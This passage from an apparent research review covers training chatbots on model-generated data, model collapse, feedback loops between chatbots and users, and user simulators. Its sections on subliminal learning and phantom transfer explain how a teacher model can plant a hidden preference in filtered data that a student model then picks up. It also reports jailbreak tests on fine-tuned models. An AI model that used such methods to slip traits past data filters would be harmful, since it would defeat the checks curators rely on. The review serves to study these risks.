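*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) used a related penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities. While the model learned new facts, its accuracy on other facts held at 91%, compared with 78% to 84% for methods that restrict changes to its weights.

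Training a model on its own wording keeps it close to what it already does, including its habits. Yang's rewrites removed the human wording from the training set, so they couldn't have made the model's prose more varied, as human replies might. Shenfeld's team checked that their method hadn't just made the model repeat the solutions it already produced most often. They allowed up to 128 attempts at each problem, and the trained model outperformed the original at every number of attempts. None of these teams had each new model rewrite the previous one's answers, so their results don't show how much variety would survive several rounds.

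### Preferences hidden in numbers

A shared base model can also transmit traits that nobody would notice in the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. A typical experiment works like this:

1. Tell a chatbot, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue thousands of number sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
2. Discard any output that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
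3. Fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining sequences. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal, using 50 different phrasings.

In many cases, the student says "cat" much more often than before. Cloud's team found the effect consistently in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, the open model they tested. They concluded that the teacher and student must share a base model for the effect to occur.

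One proposed explanation is that a model's words are entangled, so a change that makes "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. A teacher model that favors owls therefore writes those numbers slightly more often. A student model with the same starting weights has the same entanglement, so training it on those numbers also makes "owl" more likely. In a different model, the same numbers would be tied to other words. Researchers still disagree about the exact mechanism.

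Researchers have also disagreed about whether subliminal learning matters outside unusual training set-ups. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small matrices that are added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how many independent directions the changes can take. With 10,000 examples, the effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when the team trained all the weights. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

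The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Before training, Qwen produced "wolf" 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it produced "wolf" up to 50.4% of the time with its standard system prompt, but only about 13% with an empty one. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably.

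*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the pattern across ranks came from using the same learning rate, the size of each training step, for every rank. When the team adjusted the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks had the strongest effect. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that favored cats, a student trained at rank 1 named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly, so the effect doesn't require LoRA. Repeating a small dataset 40 times was less effective than adding new examples. The team reported results for whichever learning rate produced the strongest preference, so the figures show how large the effect can get, not what an average training run would produce.

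Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. In Feuer and Hegde's tests, Qwen2-7B learned best from the chat version of the same model, but hidden preferences also pass most easily between models that share a base. A company that fine-tunes each new chatbot from the same base model on its predecessor's replies creates these conditions in every generation. Feuer and Hegde didn't look for hidden preferences, and those in the number experiments were simple and deliberately planted, so it is unclear how much an ordinary chatbot passes on this way.

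Visible habits can pass between models that don't share a base model. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, readily copied Qwen's headings and bold type. A curator can see those habits in the data and edit them out, but the only obvious protection against hidden ones is to generate the data with a model from a different family than the one being trained, which may lower quality somewhat.

That protection is weaker for conversation than for numbers. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model that favors, for example, the United Kingdom answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to show the preference. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquire it, even when their base model differs from the teacher's. Follow-up work suggests that subtle traces of the preference remain in the wording, and that people and judge models can often find them by reading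 the answers.

The problem can also occur when people wrote the answers. In a method called logit-linear selection, researchers instruct a model to love owls and use it only to score pairs of existing answers. They keep the pairs in which the instruction most increases the model's preference for the better-rated answer. Feng's team applied this method to public collections that included Stack Exchange, where people wrote the answers, and found that student models trained on the selected pairs could pick up the love of owls.

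## Replies from several models, and different kinds of human text

To keep a chatbot from inheriting one model's habits, a curator can collect replies from several models. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested whether this keeps the chatbot's output more varied and how it affects the chatbot's safeguards and its preference for its own writing.

### One model's replies or four

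The experiment used Dolly, the dataset written by Databricks employees, which supplied about 13,500 training questions. Schaffelder and Gatt prepared three kinds of training set from the same questions:

- Human: the employees' own answers.
- Single-source: one Llama 3.1 model answers every question.
- Multi-source: four models each answer a random quarter of the questions. One of the four is the Llama model from the single-source set.

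The researchers made the synthetic sets with small models (about 7 to 10 billion parameters), medium ones (70 to 123 billion) and large ones such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on replies from the small models only, and the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B on replies from models of all three sizes. Each example is one question and one answer, so the results don't cover longer conversations.

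The human answers were shorter, averaging 79 tokens, while the models' averages ranged from 165 to 308. The human answers also used a wider vocabulary. From curves fitted to the data, the researchers estimated that a million tokens of human answers contain about 64,000 different words, compared with about 43,000 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The table shows four measures taken after fine-tuning. The first is the original Llama's perplexity on the fine-tuned model's replies, which is low when the replies are predictable. The second is the fine-tuned model's perplexity on human answers kept out of training. The last two run from 0 to 100 and are higher when fewer short word sequences repeat, one within a single reply and the other across a sample of 100 replies.

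| Model and training data | Original Llama's perplexity on its replies | Its perplexity on human answers | Variety within replies | Variety between replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no fine-tuning | 1.30 | 8.33 | 75.1 | 55.1 |
| 8B, one small model | 1.26 | 11.04 | 73.1 | 53.7 |
| 8B, four small models | 1.38 | 6.88 | 75.5 | 53.0 |
| 8B, human answers | 2.68 | 4.34 | 76.6 | 52.1 |
| 70B, no fine-tuning | 1.20 | 5.94 | 78.1 | 58.4 |
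| 70B, one medium model | 1.15 | 5.86 | 75.8 | 55.1 |
| 70B, four medium models | 1.26 | 4.42 | 77.4 | 58.9 |
| 70B, human answers | 2.41 | 3.68 | 80.6 | 61.5 |

Training the 8B model for a single round on its own replies made it a third worse at predicting human answers, while training it on replies from four models made it better. Training on the four models' replies also made its output less predictable to the original Llama, though training on human answers had a much larger effect.

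The evidence on variety between replies is weaker. For the 8B model, training on replies from four models gave slightly less variety than training on replies from one, and every kind of fine-tuning reduced this variety. For the 70B model, four source models gave a score 1 to 4.5 points higher than one, depending on the size of the source models. With four large models, the variety score reached 61.7, about the same as with human answers. Differences in meaning, measured with embeddings, were not significant, which fits Guo's finding that wording loses variety sooner than meaning does.

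The comparison is also confounded because the single source was always a Llama model, from the same family as the model being trained. No run used replies from Qwen alone or Gemma alone, so the benefit may come from unfamiliar replies rather than from the number of sources. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of diversity from the other effects of mixing models with different styles and safety training.

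### Weaker safeguards

Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a chatbot easier to misuse. Schaffelder and Gatt gave each model 886 plainly harmful requests. They also made 1,120 harder prompts by combining 40 such requests with 28 jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get round a model's safety training. Llama-3.1-70B rated how harmful each reply was, from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of replies rated 4 or 5.

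| Training data | 8B, plain requests | 8B, jailbreaks | 70B, plain requests | 70B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.3 | 38.0 | 5.5 | 14.1 |
| Human answers | 47.2 | 54.5 | 23.7 | 48.4 |
| One small model | 3.9 | 66.3 | 7.7 | 64.1 |
| Four small models | 2.1 | 59.4 | 1.9 | 39.6 |
| One medium model | – | – | 5.9 | 21.9 |
| Four medium models | – | – | 4.5 | 28.8 |
| One large model | – | – | 3.5 | 30.1 |
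| Four large models | – | – | 6.0 | 50.8 |

Only the human answers did much damage on plain requests. But the 8B model trained on them wrote badly, averaging 2.8 out of 5 for quality on these requests, compared with 4.9 for the models trained on synthetic replies. When asked how to steal from an office, it listed 52 nearly identical tips. Models trained on synthetic replies still refused most plain requests, but when a jailbreak worked, their answers were more likely to be usable.

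Training on replies from several models reduced harmful replies when those models were small and increased them when they were medium or large. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that large models differ in their rules about what to refuse, so a mixture of their replies gives conflicting examples, but they didn't test this. The reversal could also come from the particular models they chose, since they used only one set of four at each size. The harm ratings also depend on a Llama model, and no person checked a sample of them.

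### Preference for one's own writing

Many language models favour their own text when they act as judges. To measure this, Schaffelder and Gatt collected summaries of 100 news articles from the generating models and from people, and had the Llama models choose between pairs of them. The original 8B model's average preference was 80% for its own summaries, 55% for those of the other three models and 5% for human ones.

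For the 8B model, fine-tuning narrowed the gap between its own summaries and those of other models from 26 percentage points to 19 with one source and 16 with four, and human answers eliminated it. For the 70B model, the gap fell from 24 points to between 12 and 18 with one source, about 12 with four, and 6 with human answers.

The 8B model may not have improved after training on human answers, because it gave every writer, human or machine, between 49% and 51%, as a judge choosing at random would. The 70B model is better evidence of improvement, because it favoured itself less but kept clear preferences among the other models. It still gave human summaries only 10%. When the judges instead rated summaries one at a time, the 70B model showed almost no self-preference even before fine-tuning, so the bias depends partly on how the judge is asked.

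### Why blending didn't raise benchmark scores

Feuer and Hegde found no overall benefit from mixing sources. In two tests with 500,000 WildChat conversations, they took about half the replies from one model and half from another. Mixing replies from Llama-3.1-8B's chat version and Qwen2-7B gave an average benchmark score of 0.36, compared with 0.37 and 0.35 when each model's replies were used alone. Mixing Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B also gave 0.36, compared with 0.37 and 0.36 alone. They concluded that curators should look for the best replies rather than a wide range.

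Mixing replies from different models gave no benefit on average, but results varied across individual benchmarks. The mixture of the two large models' replies scored 6.82 on MT-Bench, higher than either source alone (6.51 and 6.39). The mixture of the two small models' replies scored 18.6% on AlpacaEval, lower than either source alone (21.0% and 19.5%). Differences this small could be noise.

This result is compatible with Schaffelder and Gatt's because mixing sources averages their scores but increases variety. Suppose four models each lay out replies in their own fixed way, and a chatbot trained on equal shares of their replies copies both the layouts and the quality in proportion. Its average score is the average of the four models' scores, so it can't beat a chatbot trained only on the best source. But two of its replies picked at random will have different layouts 75% of the time, whereas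 with a single source they never will. A benchmark that grades one reply at a time doesn't measure this variety.

Feuer and Hegde didn't measure how varied their trained models' wording was, and Schaffelder and Gatt didn't run general benchmarks, so it is unclear how much helpfulness a curator would have to give up for a given gain in variety.

### Variety of the wrong kind

Varied synthetic data can still be poor training data. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) made synthetic datasets at seven levels of diversity for two tasks, answering questions about long stories and completing five-sentence stories. For question answering, they lowered diversity by replacing some generated questions with paraphrases of others. For story completion, they changed the number of topics the generating model could draw on. They then fine-tuned models with 124 million,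 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and measured their loss on the original test sets.

In the main comparison, more diverse synthetic data generally lowered the loss, but the original data always did better, even for the stories, where some synthetic sets were more diverse than the originals. The synthetic stories also differed from the originals in length and were much further from them on a standard measure of distance between distributions (2.5 to 3.0, compared with about 0.01 for the questions). A wide range of topics made the synthetic stories more varied but no more like the human ones, and the most diverse set was the furthest from the originals.

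When the team kept the size of the training set fixed, replacing just 10% of the original examples with synthetic ones raised the loss, and larger shares raised it further. When they instead started with only about 2,000 original examples and added synthetic ones, the effect depended on the task. On the question task, the additions generally helped, and less diverse ones helped more, though the 1-billion-parameter model got worse once about 80% of its data was synthetic. On the story task, the additions hurt performance.

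Most of this fits Dohmatob's formula, in which synthetic examples help most when there are few original examples and the synthetic source is close to the real one. However, loss on the original test set is a narrow measure of usefulness, because a chatbot that gave equally good answers in different words would score worse.

### Which human text drifts fastest

The kind of human text in a training loop also affects how far the output drifts. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) compared loops that began with general tweets, tweets by US senators, two collections of Reddit posts, and opening paragraphs from Wikipedia. None of this is dialogue with a chatbot, although Reddit posts are often written to get a reply.

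Each loop ran for 20 generations. In every generation after the first, the team fine-tuned a fresh base model with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 4,000 texts drawn from a growing pool. They then added the model's output and new human texts to the pool in a fixed ratio. Because the pool retained all earlier data and kept gaining human texts, this was a much milder test than the original Wikipedia experiment.

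With general tweets, quality and variety of meaning hardly changed when a sixteenth of each batch of added text was synthetic. The losses grew when the synthetic share was an eighth or a quarter, and levelled off at about half. One Reddit collection lost both quality and variety, while another lost little of either, so the platform alone doesn't determine the outcome. With Wikipedia text, the losses were largest at intermediate synthetic shares. Kovač and colleagues suspect that models learn more readily from machine text because it fits their existing tendencies. Given an even mixture, models would learn little from the human half, as if they were training on a smaller dataset. A simple simulation with this bias produced the same pattern.

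To find out which properties mattered, the team divided four of the collections into 800 clusters of human texts and ran two loops on each, one with an eighth synthetic data and one with a quarter. They then used regression to relate the losses to six properties of the starting text. Three of the clearest patterns were:

- Varied wording went with larger losses. This was the most consistent result, significant in 11 of 18 regressions.
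- Varied meaning went with smaller losses wherever it had a significant effect.
- Higher quality went with smaller losses, and longer texts with larger ones.

Varied wording makes drift worse, possibly because, for a given range of subjects, a larger vocabulary means fewer examples of each word and so a longer tail of rare words to lose. The team suggests that keeping lexical diversity low could limit drift effectively, but this is risky advice for a curator because the experiment measured losses relative to the first generation's output. A dataset that starts with 100 ways of saying something and keeps 80 has lost a larger share than one that starts with 50 and keeps 45, but it is still more varied.

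The findings on quality also call for caution, because a Llama model assigned the scores under instructions that linked high quality to complex topics and advanced vocabulary. When the team sorted tweets by these scores and ran a separate loop for each group, the loop with the highest-scoring tweets could include more synthetic data before quality fell sharply. Sorting the Reddit posts made no strong difference.

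### Drift within one subject

Chatbots train on many kinds of text at once, so drift in one kind might spread to others. Kovač and colleagues ran 200 loops on mixtures of Wikipedia paragraphs, Reddit posts and tweets, in which each model wrote all three on request. They then tested whether the properties of each kind of human text predicted losses in each kind of output.

Of the 21 significant relationships, only three crossed from one kind of text to another, which is about as many as would appear by chance among 72 possible crossings at the usual 5% threshold. By contrast, 18 of the 36 possible relationships within a single kind of text were significant. This is good evidence that the three kinds drifted largely independently. It suggests that a chatbot's poems could deteriorate while its coding answers stay the same, although the experiment didn't test such different tasks. Some traits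 do cross between kinds of text, however. In subliminal learning, training on number sequences can change a model's favourite animal.

The political lean of generated text can also drift. The team mixed left-wing and right-wing senators' tweets in five proportions and had a Llama model rate the political lean of the output. Over the generations, neutral tweets replaced extreme ones on both sides, while the share of moderate ones stayed about the same. The average lean weakened when the human tweets were strongly partisan, but a moderate left-wing lean grew stronger and a moderate right-wing lean turned into a left-wing one. A researcher who tested only one dataset could therefore have concluded that such loops amplify, reduce or reverse bias, depending on the dataset.

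### Groups of models that learn from one another

Most of these loops had one model per generation. Kovač's team also tried up to 20, all trained on the same pool, and the share of synthetic data had much the same effect. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided the data among the models and got a different result.

The researchers repeated the Wikipedia experiment with groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of OPT-125m. In the first round, each copy trained on its own share of the human text and generated continuations of it. The researchers then pooled and shuffled all the continuations, divided them evenly among the same copies, and continued training. The total amount of text stayed fixed, so each copy in a group of 16 trained on only a sixteenth of it.

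The single model was best at first because it was trained on all the human text. But its perplexity on human text soon rose quickly, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over ten rounds, the group of four did best. With a larger model (350 million parameters), the group of 16 did best. When Hodel and West replaced 10% of the synthetic text with original text in every round, the single model benefited most and the gap narrowed, but larger groups still did better over more rounds.

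They explain this by arguing that a text is useful only if it is closer to the truth than the model already is. A model can learn little from its own output, but another model's output may contain something it missed. Another explanation is that once the training text has become poor, a model trained on a sixteenth of it has less to learn from but also suffers less damage. Hodel and West's further tests suggest that the amount of data doesn't fully account for the benefit, but it probably contributes.

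The study also uses the number of models as its measure of the group's diversity. After the first round, all the models train on random shares of the same pool, so they could become more alike even though there are still 16 of them. The main results measure perplexity on human text, which doesn't show how varied the group's writing was.

When training repeats indefinitely, the number of models matters less than where their data come from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* defines collapse as a model's error growing without limit relative to the error of a model trained on the same amount of real data. The paper proves, for linear regression and a broader class of statistical methods, that a model collapses if it has no stable source of data (either real data or a model that no longer changes) or if it keeps learning from a model that has none.

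In one example, three models train on one another, and a fourth trains mostly on real data but takes a fixed share of its data from one of the three. All four collapse. In another, several models learn from a frozen model, and none collapses. If the frozen model starts learning from one of its students, the two form a closed loop, and every model in the group collapses, including one that also receives real data.

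Such collapse can be very slow. Suppose a model gets 90% of its data from people and 10% from a second model that trains only on its own output. In linear regression, the second model's squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and about a hundredth of it passes to the first. After ten rounds, the first model's error is about 10% higher than it would be with real data alone, and after about 100 rounds it is twice as high.

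Under this theory, all the groups in Hodel and West's main experiment would eventually collapse, even the group of 16, because none received outside text after the first round. Dividing the data only delayed the damage. Adding original text in every round gives each model a stable source, which should keep its error within a limit.

A group of models that avoids collapse can still become uniform. The same paper describes earlier work by Vu and colleagues, which suggests that when every model in a group learns from all the others, the models can become more accurate but also more alike.

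## Changes in the human half: user messages and simulated users

Models that train on one another need a stable outside source of data to avoid collapse. When a chatbot trains on logs of its own conversations, the user turns may provide this because people wrote them, but they will do less to correct the chatbot if reading its replies leads users to think and write as it does. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether there is still a human baseline, free of AI influence, to sample. In some datasets, programs write the user turns as well.

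### How mutual trust can lock in an error

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which chatbots learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people, and then learn them again. They expect the loop to end in "lock-in", where one set of ideas dominates and the alternatives almost disappear.

In their model, one chatbot and N−1 users try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every user takes a noisy reading of the number and also hears the chatbot's current estimate, which pools the users' beliefs. Everyone states an estimate and a level of confidence in it. The chatbot multiplies each user's stated confidence by λ₁, and each user multiplies the chatbot's by λ₂. A value of 1 means accepting the stated confidence in full, and 0.1 means dividing it by ten.

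The trouble comes from double counting. Users treat the chatbot's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs. If cₜ is a user's confidence in round t, and pₜ is the part that the user's own readings justify, the equations reduce to

$$c_t = p_t + (N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2\,c_{t-2}$$

Existing confidence takes two rounds to pass from the users to the chatbot and back, and is multiplied by (N−1)λ₁λ₂ each time. If this factor is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and everyone converges on the true value. If it is above 1, confidence from the first few readings grows exponentially, while new readings add confidence only at a steady rate and never outweigh the early ones. The users become increasingly certain of an estimate determined by chance errors in those early readings.

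The threshold is therefore (N−1)λ₁λ₂ = 1. With N = 101, there are 100 users, and 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so lock-in occurs if each side gives the other slightly more than a tenth of the trust it claims to deserve. If both values are 0.2, each trip multiplies old confidence by 4, and five trips multiply it by 1,024. A chatbot with millions of users isn't necessarily far above the threshold, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people give each member of a large group less weight.

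The theorem also implies only that the final estimate will not be exactly right. In the example with both values at 0.2, the users' independent errors mostly cancel out, and the equations imply that the final error is typically about 6% of the error in a single reading. The false certainty is more worrying than this error. The model leaves out fact-checking, conversations between users, and any biases a real chatbot might have, which would not cancel out.

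The team also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano were given opinions from a Reddit debating forum and consulted another copy, which summarised the group's views in an authoritative tone. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows how a small language model behaves when told to trust an authority, and people may behave differently.

### Looking for lock-in in WildChat

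Qiu's team analysed 837,989 real WildChat conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They first removed 97,809 conversations whose opening text matched that of many others, because most of these came from programs using the site for free access to ChatGPT. A language model then listed the concepts in each conversation, and software arranged 5.4 million of them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad groups nearer the root.

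Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how far apart in this tree the concepts in users' messages are. For any two concepts u and v, take the smallest branch that contains both. If |T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree and |T_uv| the number in that branch, then

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log\,\mathrm{E}\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

where E is the average over random pairs of concepts from the messages. In a tree of a million concepts, D is 1 if every pair meets only at the root, 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of 1,000 concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. The measure is very sensitive to exact repetition. If just one pair in 1,000 is identical, an otherwise perfectly varied set of messages also scores about 0.5. A handful of WildChat's heavy users with a favourite subject could therefore move the score.

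Qiu's team focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When the team analysed all concepts and restored the users suspected of being programs, variety fell for both models. The long-term trend therefore only partially supports the hypothesis.

In the second test, the team looked for a bend in the trend each time OpenAI replaced a model version. They fitted one curve to the data before the change and another to the data after it, then checked whether the slopes differed where the curves met. People's interests usually shift gradually, so a sudden bend on the day of the change suggests that the new version caused it. The trend in lineage diversity for value-laden concepts bent downwards at all three changes with enough data, one for GPT-4 and two for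 GPT-3.5. Other measures of variety mostly agreed on the first two changes but were inconclusive for the most recent GPT-3.5 version.

Even a genuine bend wouldn't prove a feedback loop, because a new version may answer political questions differently, and so change what people ask, without having learned anything from recent users. Qiu's team couldn't see the data OpenAI had trained each version on, and assumed that it included recent conversations much like those in WildChat.

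The new version might also have attracted different people. To check this, the team tested whether messages from individual users among the most active 1% became less varied after each version change, controlling for the date, language, message length and other factors. Six regressions, each with a different measure or selection of data, all estimated a fall, but only two were statistically significant. For the main measure, the p-value was 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The six regressions largely reuse the same people's messages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. Qiu and colleagues call their findings "early-stage evidence" and say they aren't yet certain why variety dropped.

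*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) gives a reason to rely more on the weaker per-user results than on the overall trends. The study followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for six months in 2024. Messages grew more complex overall, but the change within individuals was only about a third as large. Most of the trend came from new users who differed from earlier ones. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat has unusually many expert users and a lot of automated traffic, which supports Gupta and colleagues' warning that its users aren't typical.

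### Habits that form within a few chats

If chatbots make people write alike, different users' messages should become more similar over time. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, looked for this in the opening messages of about 140,000 WildChat conversations from 7,955 users. They separated what each person asked for from the wording around it, such as "please" or "can you".

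Individuals did become repetitive. Regular users settled on two to four types of wording within about five conversations and seldom added another, although they kept making new kinds of request, about two for every three conversations. Early choices tended to last. Those who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Across 13 such expressions, later use was 6 to 49 times as common among people who had used the expression early. The pattern remained when the researchers allowed for individual tendencies, such as general politeness, but they don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

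However, different users did not become more alike. The average embedding distance between two users' wording stayed at about 0.156, well above the 0.08 to 0.11 between one user's successive messages. A curator who wants varied user turns should therefore collect messages from more people rather than more messages from each person.

Zhu and colleagues also examined 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. These users' first messages to GPT-4 differed from their last messages to GPT-3.5 more than those last messages differed from one another. The researchers see this as a return to experimenting. The result shows that people changed their wording, but not that the new wording was more varied. It also doesn't contradict the drops that Qiu's team found, which concern the ideas in messages rather than the phrasing.

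Users might still pick up the chatbot's style within a conversation. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much more likely people are to use a type of word, such as an article or a pronoun, just after the other speaker has used it. WildChat users scored 0.035 on common function words. Scores in two collections of conversations between people ranged from 0.020 to 0.036, so users echo ChatGPT about as much as they would another person. ChatGPT echoed its users about twice as much, at 0.068, and the gap was wider for common nouns (0.442 against 0.141). The model echoed users more than they echoed it in all eight languages tested.

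This is reassuring about single conversations, but Blevins measured only immediate imitation, not lasting changes. Even an ordinary amount of imitation could have an unusual effect if millions of people imitate the same partner.

### Machine wording in human text

The way people speak outside chat shows signs of lasting change. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews studies of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common in these recordings after its release. Some speakers may have read scripts that a chatbot helped write, but a separate study of unscripted podcasts found the same trend.

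Chatbots can also change the content of people's writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a language model. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But participants decided how much to use it, so those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more.

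A second experiment avoids this problem. The team had models from three companies revise 86 student essays from 2021 that the students had also revised by hand. The students made small changes that went in many directions, while the models made larger changes that pushed the essays in the same direction. The models altered the essays' meaning even when asked to correct only the grammar. A user turn that contains a draft revised this way is partly machine-written, although a dataset would label it human.

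Paying people to write new messages doesn't guarantee human text either. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had paid online workers for written answers. Of these, 44 had noticed machine-written responses, and six of them had kept some in their data without marking them. Nine respondents admitted to using AI to fill in the survey. Earlier studies estimated that 30% to 40% of online workers use language models for writing tasks. Text from before ChatGPT avoids the problem, but it doesn't include conversations with modern chatbots.

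### Training a model to write user turns

Developers who need more user turns than people supply often tell an assistant model to play the user, but its messages are usually too polished. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of search assistants, simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Even when the model was told to write short messages or shown real examples, a classifier could still distinguish simulated from real sessions with a score of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

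Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead trained a model, UserLM, to write as users do. They reversed the usual loss mask, so that the user turns became the training targets, and used 343,951 English conversations from WildChat:

1. GPT-4o summarises what the user wanted from the conversation, leaving out the details.
2. The model sees this summary and the conversation so far, and learns to write the user's next message.
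3. After the last reply, it learns to produce a special token that ends the conversation.

A conversation with three user turns therefore provides four training examples. The larger version, UserLM-8b, was trained from the base version of Llama 3 8B. Starting from the chat version gave worse results, probably because that model had already learned to write like an assistant.

The table compares UserLM-8b with GPT-4o told to play a user. The human figures come from PRISM, a separate collection of conversations with chatbots.

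| Measure (%) | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with the wording of the summary | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| AI detector's average rating as human-written | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Stayed in the user's role when the chatbot asked for the answer | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |

When playing the user, GPT-4o often slipped back into answering questions, as the simulated users in UltraChat had done. It also almost never ended a conversation, while UserLM was fairly good at stopping where real users had. UserLM's wording was as varied as that of real users, though an average like this can hide a loss of rare kinds of request.

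GPT-4o also did worse as the assistant on coding and maths tasks when UserLM played the user, scoring 57.4%, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but that isn't certain, because no people played the user on the same tasks and UserLM often added demands that weren't part of them.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 participants play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The customer service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with general-purpose models, which volunteered information and rarely expressed annoyance. It succeeded less often with UserLM than with people.

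On Zhou and colleagues' index of resemblance to human users, people scored 92.7 out of 100, the best simulator 76.0 and UserLM-8b 62.0. UserLM-8b packed too many details into its messages and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute its low success rate to difficulty following complicated role instructions. Its advantage in open-ended chat therefore doesn't carry over to tasks with a detailed script.

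### Which simulated users produce better assistants

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues at Berkeley tested user simulators by their effect on the assistants trained with them. Each assistant started from the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and practised on conversations of up to five exchanges with a simulated user. Reinforcement learning rewarded it when two judge models rated a conversation highly. Only the simulator differed between runs. One kind was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to play a user, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on the user turns in WildChat, much like UserLM.

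The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original one. WildBench is a set of difficult requests from WildChat users, and judge models grade the answers. In the user study, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

| Simulated user during training | Wins on WildBench (%) | Wins with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
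| Model told to play a user | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| The same, after a real opening message | 59.9 | – |
| The same, with a randomly chosen personality | 61.3 | – |
| Model fine-tuned on real user turns | 68.4 | 58.1 |

In the user study, training against the role-playing model brought no detectable benefit. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator beat both the original assistant and the one trained against the role-playing model, winning 57.3% of comparisons with the latter. WildBench may favour the simulator-trained assistant, because the benchmark and the simulator's training data both come from WildChat users. The user study is better evidence because its participants came from elsewhere, but it covered only writing tasks. On WildBench, the simulator-trained assistant's advantage over the one trained against the role-playing model was largest in creative writing and not significant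 in maths or coding.

The assistant trained with the role-player raised its average score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but scored only 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 with the role-player and 82.5 with the fine-tuned simulator. Facebook's bargaining agents had likewise gained points against a copy of themselves that they couldn't gain against people.

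Using a larger or newer model as the role-player made no significant difference, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate on WildBench from 68.4% to 75.0%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently but no more like a real user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model captures more of how people write.

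A simulator built this way still depends on a supply of human messages, and it could go out of date as users and assistants change. To test this, the team built a second simulator from later WildChat conversations with newer models. When tested with the newer simulator, the assistant trained with the original fine-tuned simulator scored 82.8, and the best of those trained with role-players scored 76.8.

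## Filtering, weighting and checking machine-written text

Developers need to know which text people wrote if they want to train a simulator on real user turns or keep human data in a training loop. Identifying it has become harder, and researchers have looked for ways to make mixed or machine-written text safer to train on.

### Text of unknown origin

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector over 490,000 English-language web pages for the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* The pages came from 49 snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026. In the latest snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. The 35% figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew warns that these aren't a random sample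 of the web.

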